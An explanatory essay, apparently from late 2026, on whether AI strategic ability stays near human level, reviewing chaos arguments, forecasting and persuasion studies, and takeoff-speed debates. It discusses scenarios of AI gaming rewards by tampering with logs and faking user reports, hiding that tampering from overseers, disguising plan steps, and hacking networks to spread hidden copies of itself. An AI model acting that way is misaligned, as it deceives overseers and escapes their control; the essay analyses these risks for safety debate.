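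Several commenters replied that companies and voters choose leaders for many qualities, so leaders' average intelligence is weak evidence of how much intelligence helps. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and overall fitness to lead is 0.25, and only the fittest person in every thousand becomes a leader. Leaders would then average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in fitness, but only 0.25 × 3.4, or 0.85, in intelligence, which happens to match the average for large-company executives. Yet the returns to intelligence don't diminish in this example, because each extra standard deviation adds the same modest amount to fitness, a quarter of a standard deviation.

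Some evidence suggests that selection works this way. Dal Bó and colleagues also had a leadership score, which psychologists assigned after an interview about traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the population average, a slightly larger lead than they had on the cognitive test. Academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest leadership scores among the elite occupations. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, likewise found that Swedish chief executives differ from other highly skilled workers most in noncognitive ability.

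Adams and colleagues found that executives' pay rose almost linearly with cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, as one would expect if returns to these traits did not diminish within the human range. But the correlations were fairly low, and in an earlier version of the study the three traits together explained less than a quarter of the pay gap between chief executives and the rest of the population. Pay is also a poor measure of how good someone's strategy is.

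The Swedish figures suggest that being cleverer than other people gives a leader only a modest advantage. They can't show what would happen far above the human range, because the data include nobody at that level. Edelman conceded in the discussion that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that even if more intelligence would make executives better, they might get the same benefit from short-term AI tools.

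### Growth that does not settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied in the discussion that the essay misapplies chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed bounds, as temperatures in the atmosphere do. Over time such a system loses all trace of where it started, and the best long-range forecast is a fixed spread of outcomes, called a stationary distribution. Kosoy argues that wealth and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters here. Both have grown for a very long time without settling down, so an advantage gained today can persist and compound.

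Two investors who start with the same amount of money illustrate the difference. Neither can predict any particular year, but if one earns 2 percent a year and the other 3 percent, the second will have about 63 percent more money than the first after fifty years. The second investor doesn't need a long-range forecast, only a slightly better way of turning resources into more resources.

Barak answered that the future can be split into two parts. One is a trend that may well keep growing, but a simple rule predicts it about as well as anything can. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. Noise harms complicated rules more than simple ones, and he cited theorems in the analysis of Boolean functions (rules that turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer) in support. Suppose each of 20 coin flips has a 5 percent chance of being misreported. Someone relying on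 the reports will be right about the first coin 95 percent of the time, but right about whether the total number of heads is odd only 56 percent of the time, because every misreport flips that answer.

Barak's answer works for forecasting, since a straight line through past growth is hard to beat, but it works less well for acting. Kosoy argued that a capable agent can change how fast its own resources grow, and it can do that through a long series of short-term successes in engineering and science, the fields where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

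The pinball example led to a similar confusion between predicting and acting. Heninger concluded that good players avoid the chaos and develop their skill where the table is more predictable. A reader of his essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that the calculation describes a table with no player, so it can't be used to judge how good a player could become. Players don't have to foresee twelve bounces, because they can wait for the ball to come back to the flippers and aim again, which removes most of the accumulated error. Governments and companies also correct their course as they go, and intelligence can help with each correction even if it can't help them predict the final outcome.

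Anyone who argues from chaos also has to explain why people can plan at all. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the reasoning "chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so planning is limited, so superintelligence is impossible" would rule out humans just as well. Defenders of the argument must mean that people have already found most of the regularities that planners can use. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay said that humans would have to be close to the best possible performance at long-term strategy, so that even a computer the size of Jupiter would be only about as good a chief executive as a human. That might be true, but chaos theory doesn't establish it, and Go players once wrongly thought that they were nearly perfect.

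### Winning with short plans

Even if long-term plans are useless, an AI system can still make short-term ones. One commenter suggested that a system with no advantage in long-term planning would instead use its superior engineering to break into computer networks and install hidden copies of its own software on as many machines as possible. Barak and Edelman already grant that AI will surpass people at hacking, so their argument gives no reason to think this would fail.

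Another commenter described how a long-term conflict could develop out of short-term skills. A company might reward a programming system for results in the first hour after release, such as low running costs and few user complaints. The system might learn to tamper with the logs or fake the user reports. When the company discovers this weeks later, it trains the system on those cases as examples of what to avoid. The system may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would *eventually* catch. In the second case its goals extend weeks ahead, even though nobody intended that and its planning ability may be no better than a person's. The commenter guessed at a 40 percent chance of a significant problem like this if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Someone replied, doubting that systems could hide their tampering so well, because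 some of the damage would affect the company's profits and alarm its managers.

Barak and Edelman are more optimistic about defence. AI tools could help people write software with mathematical proofs that it resists certain attacks, which would also protect against human criminals. Barak added in the discussion that hacking is fairly well specified, since people already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and this makes it a good task for short-term AI working for defenders. Whether defenders would keep up does not depend on whether AI can out-plan them over decades.

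### Persuasion, elections and relative power

Barak and Edelman say little about the strategic domains other than planning. They compare persuasion to trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone, where human intelligence seems to help little. A commenter replied that people are much better at this than other dogs are, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made claims of this kind that are easier to test in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system could beat most individual forecasters, or persuade people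 to do things that aren't against their interests, without proving either prediction wrong.

Barak's later writing relies less on a ceiling. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he expects AI to reach roughly human-level general ability within two to four years, and to become superhuman in a growing number of respects over a similar period. He still doubts that intelligence is what usually limits attackers. In his view, many large attacks, from Pearl Harbor onwards, mostly failed to advance the attackers' aims, and would never have happened if the attackers had foreseen the consequences better. But his main argument, which concerns danger rather than predictability, is now that the harm a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Humanity could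 similarly survive a hostile superintelligence if friendly ones greatly outmatched it.

### Whether a planner with limited foresight is easy to foresee

Chaos limits what an AI system can foresee, but it also limits how well people can foresee what the system will do. A planner that keeps adapting to unpredictable events will be at least as hard to predict as the events are. If a general's orders depend on next month's weather, for example, an enemy who can't forecast the weather will struggle to predict the orders.

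The argument does help indirectly, by narrowing the kinds of plan worth worrying about. Plans that depend on a long chain of delicate manipulations will fail, so a sensible system would not attempt them. It would prefer plans that work in many circumstances, such as acquiring money, computing power, allies and access, and then waiting for an opportunity. Karnofsky was able to list these kinds of plan in advance. If the ceiling is real, people should mostly be able to foresee the kinds of long-range plan a system would make, even if it is far more intelligent than they are.

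Barak also expects useful plans to consist of steps that people can understand. An engineer, human or AI, will propose a change because it makes a website faster by a stated amount, rather than because of a long predicted chain of responses between the company and its competitors that ends with the company dominating the market. One commenter thought understandable plans were the most likely outcome, but warned that training could undo this. If developers reward a system for succeeding and penalise any step that looks bad to them, they may teach it to disguise its steps.

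Plans that depend on technical skill are much less reassuring. A security team may correctly predict that a system will try to break into its servers without knowing that the flaw it will use exists. The more AI surpasses people in engineering and science, as Barak and Edelman expect it to, the more often a familiar kind of plan will include a step that nobody thought possible. Their argument also concerns the *typical* return to intelligence in long-range strategy. One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that is beyond human understanding and gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

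## How well the systems of 2026 do at strategy compared with research

If Christiano is right, AI systems that have started to change research should not yet be much better than able people at strategy. Barak and Edelman expect the same of much later systems, at least for long-range plans. By 2026 AI was speeding up research at some of the companies that build it, which allows a first check of the premise that such systems are near human level at strategy.

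Strategy is too broad to test as a single skill. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on which AI abilities could cost humanity control of its future, divides it into three groups:

- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups of people;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and gathering resources over years, while adjusting the plans as circumstances change.

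The essay is about AI agents that are better than "the best groups of humans" at strategic action in the real world. This high standard covers resources as well as skill, so a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop would not meet it. One commenter objected that the standard will also keep rising, because groups of people will have their own AI tools. Most comparisons between AI and people use a lower standard, such as individual experts or a team of ten.

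The essay also describes a way strategy might lag behind research, though it calls this implausible. Systems produced by a very fast cycle of automated AI research would have to learn about people mainly from records, with little chance to interact with them during training. They might therefore fail to become superhuman strategists at any realistic cost.

### How much research AI does

The best-known figure comes from Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic said its model Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's own scale of automation, at which humans supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on Claude's judgement of how much Claude had done.

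OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

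METR, an outside nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. The company's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

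The estimate is also uncertain because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to the public. Still, the estimate is far lower than those of some employees, who said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The difference may arise partly because working faster on code does not make experiments finish sooner.

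The METR estimate fits Greenblatt's guess that an AI could double the pace of progress while seeming no smarter than an ordinary engineer. But one company working twice as fast does not yet transform research on a historic scale.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested research judgement by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished AI research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Another run of one project, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way. Two projects are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that an agent can be good enough to build and run an experiment but not to decide what the experiment should be or what it shows.

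### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting is the easiest strategic skill to measure, because anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

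Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their performance on other questions, so that a bot can't make the team by getting lucky on the shared questions. It then combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the Pros. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
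|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026 the bots and the Pros answered 99 of the same questions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is also compatible with a small lead for the bots. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

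In December, Wilson (2026) reported the most recent comparison of Pro and bot teams in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two teams were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94 percent of the time. Individual Pros still had an edge over individual bots, but it shrank from spring, when nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, to summer, when four did. Adding weaker bots to the bot team did not help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

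On 5 September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

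The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, because its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Luck also matters a great deal, because the Cup has only about fifty questions, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten). During the summer, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at only 15 percent.

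The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions, a method it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time.

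Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, which combine fresh human forecasts. The Pros' lead in those tournaments, which Good Judgment cited as large, had almost disappeared by 2026.

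Another worry is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse than the market prices they were shown. After allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly done better than the prices. That includes the superforecasters' median forecast, so the result doesn't show that people have an insight that AI lacks.

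Two papers from late 2026 report similar results using the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), human forecasters scored 0.134 on questions from a prediction market, while the best AI agent scored 0.147.

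The other paper, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), used 287 questions about events that had already happened. The leading agents matched the market consensus once they could search an archive. On about a quarter of the questions, agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave one side 75 percent would also do worse than 50 percent on a quarter of questions, so this result alone doesn't show that the agents forecast badly. In tests on past events, information about the outcome can leak into the research, which *AI forecasting in 2026* gives as a reason to distrust earlier claims that bots had matched superforecasters.

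Much of AI forecasters' success seems to come from the amount of research they do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. The forecaster thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long.

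AI has not meaningfully outperformed trained people at forecasting, which is consistent with the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025. They argued that events contain so much randomness that people are already close to the best possible accuracy. But an AI that was still improving would also perform about as well as people when it first caught up. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he expected the trend to show within two years which explanation was right.

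### The forecasts that a strategist needs

Most tournament questions are about what will happen. A strategist more often needs a conditional forecast of what will happen *if* they take a certain action and how other people will respond. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the piece in late 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

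Even an accurate conditional forecast may not be enough for a strategist to decide what to do. Suppose a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition. An opposition victory would then be a sign of economic trouble to come, even if the opposition's policies were harmless. Someone deciding whether to support the opposition needs to know what its victory would *cause*.

Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can rerun an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference the change made. Real politics is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but the game may show how much worse AI does on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

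Forecasts about AI itself are also unusually poor. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts see this as a single large error that affects many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened before, works badly in this field. Either way, AI forecasters are least reliable about AI progress, which people would need to predict to prepare for later systems.

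### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The conversation usually lasted about 15 minutes, and participants then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

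The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and recruited the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy proposals, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

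| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

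The AI won largely by writing more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness. True and false claims were about equally persuasive.

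The capability gap excludes advantages in speed, and the AI was more persuasive than a very good debater only when it could use its speed. At the same pace, it was about as persuasive. Its method was also easy to understand afterwards, since a debater who could type five times as much might well have done the same thing.

The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

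Most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign that spoke to people the day before a vote would still benefit, but an AI would have to keep talking to people to retain their support.

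Participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion either, which concerned getting people to act *against* their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy or giving a few pence to a well-known charity is hardly acting against one's interests. An engineer asked by an AI to hand over a password would have much more to lose, and would have reason to be suspicious.

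### Coalitions and plans that last for years

Coalition building takes more than persuasion. Members must agree on what each will contribute and trust one another to deliver it, even if one of them gets a better offer. A fifteen-minute conversation with one stranger doesn't test any of this. It doesn't test delegation either, which depends on choosing the right people and noticing when they are failing.

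Some work on AI as a strategist does little to measure strategic skill. In *AI as Strategist* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini several strategy scenarios and had them react to one another's moves. He saw signs of a future in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day and even systems that can identify the risks of escalation drift towards conflict. This is some evidence of how the systems tend to behave, but it doesn't show how well they would do against an experienced diplomat or general. Mazarr himself calls the evidence anecdotal.

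*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, is based mainly on interviews with senior national security figures. It lists as an open question what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating tactics. None of the interviewees felt confident about predicting AI's effect on international security. Several thought that the ability of armed forces to absorb the technology would matter more than the technology itself.

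The paper does suggest a measure of planning that might be useful, the planner's horizon. This is the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably work out the consequences of a move, given limited time and information. A trap is a move that looks attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. Suppose a convenient supply route leaves an army stranded after six further decisions. A general who can look only five decisions ahead will take the route, while one who can look six ahead will avoid it. The second general can also lay such traps for the first.

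A slight improvement in planning can therefore produce a sudden change in results, and a test that averages over many easy problems could miss it. But the example assumes that consequences can be predicted six decisions ahead, which Barak and Edelman would doubt is possible in real politics or business.

War games and simulated businesses can only partly make up for the lack of real tests. A simulation can fit years of decisions into an afternoon, so researchers can compare AI and human players many times. A high score shows that a system can plan well under the simulation's rules and against the opponents provided, but real rivals can change the rules, bring in outsiders or refuse to play.

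No one has had time to watch a modern AI carry out a ten-year plan, and the same limit affects long-range forecasting. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test.

### Whether strategy lags behind research

The evidence supports different verdicts for different skills:

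| Skill | AI compared with experts in late 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events some months ahead | Near | Whether AI will keep improving past the best people |
| Forecasting the effects of an action | Probably below | The verdict rests on an old test and expert opinion |
| Persuading strangers by text | Above, but about equal at human speed | Most of the effect fades within months |
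| Persuading people against their interests | Unknown | Experiments have asked for little sacrifice |
| Coalition building and delegation | Unknown | Short conversations don't test trust |
| Planning over years | Unknown | Capable systems are too new |

AI is near human level at the strategic skills that researchers have measured well, as the second premise says it should be, but it is no weaker at them than at research. General-purpose systems out-persuaded world-class debaters at about the time that Kirgis and colleagues found similar systems producing research that experts rejected. Christiano expected research ability to come first, partly because of what developers would train for, but the AI in the persuasion experiments was an ordinary commercial system instructed to supply information.

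The comparison is a little unfair to Christiano, who was thinking of attempts to mislead an overseer rather than short chats with strangers. It also puts research at a disadvantage, because the persuaders had about fifteen minutes while a research project takes weeks or months. In fifteen minutes, an AI can also write and test code that would take a good engineer much longer.

The systems of 2026 may match or beat experts at short tasks, in both research and strategy, and do worse as tasks grow longer and depend more on deciding what to do next. If so, the lack of superhuman strategists is due more to the length of strategic plans than to anything special about strategy. Developers are working to make AI reliable on longer research projects, and some of that ability could carry over to other kinds of long plans. Barak and Edelman would expect the gains in strategy to run out sooner, and no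 test in 2026 could distinguish between these possibilities.

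## The reply that AI will not stay near human level for long

By late 2026, AI was close to human experts at the strategic skills that researchers had measured well. How much this helps people predict AI depends on how long AI stays near that level. Someone can accept Christiano's argument about the first transformative systems and still expect much better planners to follow so quickly that people learn little from the first ones. This reply challenges the fourth premise, which requires AI to stay near human level long enough for foresight to be useful.

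### No ceiling at human level

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the view that AI could cause human extinction, argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. One reason it gives is that human brains are far from the best possible thinking machines. People are poor at mental arithmetic, and evolution did not shape their brains for science. Evolution also faced limits unrelated to thinking. For example, babies' heads must fit through the birth canal, and a much wider canal would make it harder to walk upright. Developers, by contrast, can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

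A transistor can also switch at least ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, MIRI notes, and a computer can have far more memory than a brain. Developers can edit an AI's software after they release it. If AI systems took over some of this editing, each improvement could make the next one easier, leading to what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

These are strong reasons to think that AI can go far beyond human ability, and Christiano agrees that it will. But AI could pass through the human range without stopping and still take ten years to do it. Hardware speed alone doesn't determine how long this takes, because computers were already far faster than neurons in the 1990s, when no program could have planned a political campaign.

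### Where the clock starts

MIRI's main evidence of speed comes from games. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo trained without any human games, took three days to go from playing at random to playing far better than any person.

The article also makes the much broader claim that AI far outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. Greenblatt replied in the online discussion that this seemed false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming, recognising dogs in pictures and shopping on websites. He said the claim was mostly true of Go only if playing "at all" meant beating one of the top thousand professionals, and he considered that threshold cherry-picked.

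A defender of the article conceded that the sentence was exaggerated. Go programs could play reasonably well by 2009, about eight years before AlphaGo Zero. Chess programs were comparable with human players in the mid-1960s and took around forty years to become far better than them. The defender still held the weaker view that once AI can compete with professionals at a narrow task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years.

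The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about where to start counting. The last row of this table uses the dates on Arbital's scale of chess programs.

| Game | Starting point | Time until far better than any person |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Programs play reasonably well (2009) | About 8 years |
| Go | Programs begin to challenge professionals | About 1 year |
| Chess | Programs are comparable with human players (mid-1960s) | About 40 years |
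| Chess | Programs are close to the best players (just before 1996) | About 10 years |

The near-human period begins when AI matches *skilled* people, so the relevant figures are one year for Go and ten for chess. Two figures that differ by a factor of ten are not enough to predict how long the period will be for strategy or research. AlphaGo Zero's three days aren't comparable, because they exclude the years researchers spent inventing the method. They do show that a single training run can cross the whole human range, and when that happens nobody gets to use the intermediate versions.

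The threshold for success also matters. The defender gave the example of a customer who needs software that recognises dogs with less than 10 percent error, when skilled people err about 5 percent of the time. AlexNet, which made neural networks famous in 2012, would not have been good enough. The first adequate systems came two or three years later and immediately did the job faster and more cheaply than people. The customer would have seen hardly any near-human period, even though accuracy had improved steadily for years.

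Yudkowsky and Christiano have also argued about which precedents to use. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten account of their debate, describes Yudkowsky citing Go, nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane, and Christiano citing chess programs, ships and the industrial revolution. Christiano thinks Go programs improved suddenly because too few people had been interested in AI to build the intermediate programs. If investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, he expects companies to build each intermediate system as soon as it becomes possible.

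That is a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but heavy investment also brings the next system sooner. In an example from the same account, an AI's IQ starts very low and triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and the AI transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate stays constant, yet the AI passes through almost the entire human range in a single year.

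### What a few years would change

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that MIRI's article left out the period he considered most important. If AI systems about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and all other remote work existed for several years before wildly superhuman ones, everyone, especially the staff of AI companies, would have clear warning that AI was hugely important. Researchers could study real systems to learn when they turn against their developers, and test remedies. They could also use the systems for safety research and for tasks they would not trust to a superintelligence.

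Shlegeris did not think this would make people safe. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent and expected the near-human systems to pose some danger themselves, though he thought people could probably control them. He also pointed out that several years of such systems would make the future harder to predict, because superintelligence would arrive in a world quite unlike today's. People might still learn a great deal in those years about how AI systems behave.

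The article's defender asked whether a three-year period near human level would change the conclusion. One participant answered that it would make a takeover seem about three times less likely. Another, more sympathetic to MIRI, replied that people who plan to use this period are too confident about what it will be like, and that their plans could all fail for the same reasons. The argument would be easier for both sides if they knew whether to expect three months or three years.

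### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

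p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January and calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates are a little longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires success 80 percent of the time. On the institute's own cyber tasks, the newest systems were ahead of the earlier trend.

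METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or longer. If a system completes most of those 31, its success rate may not fall to 50 percent anywhere in the set, and its estimated horizon then depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it published its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

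Errors in the human times can also inflate the best systems' horizons. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors might shorten those horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. This matters less for the length of the near-human period than the size of the correction suggests. If every horizon were too long by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. Cutting only the latest horizon by 60 percent would remove 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the four-month doubling time.

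A more serious worry is that the trend may reflect what companies train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Their topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, even without meaning to. One reader replied that the conclusion also rested on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data.

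The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't rely on a few long tasks. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. According to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra*, the best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. On this measure, publicly released systems have improved quickly since 2024 but have not kept accelerating.

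Neither measure shows how much better one system is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that showing this would require a scale like Celsius, on which one degree always means the same difference in temperature, and that nobody has such a scale for AI. A small gain in a benchmark score could mean a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. The measures can show that AI is improving and roughly how systems rank, but claims that it is "racing through" the human range also need an assumption about how wide that range is.

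### How many months the human range might take

Time horizons make it possible to work out what such an assumption implies. Suppose that an AI stays modestly superhuman while its time horizon rises eightfold. Since 8 = 2³, that takes three doublings. At 89 days each, the period lasts about nine months. At four months each it lasts a year, and at seven months each it lasts 21 months. Other widths give very different answers:

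| Rise in horizon | Doublings | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 times | 3 | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 64 times | 6 | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| About 1,000 times | 10 | 29 months | 40 months | 70 months |

METR's data give no reason to prefer eight to sixty-four. A system with a one-week horizon is not necessarily as good as a person, since people also do projects that last for years. A longer horizon also does not translate directly into a margin in skill like the one between a world champion and another grandmaster.

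Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

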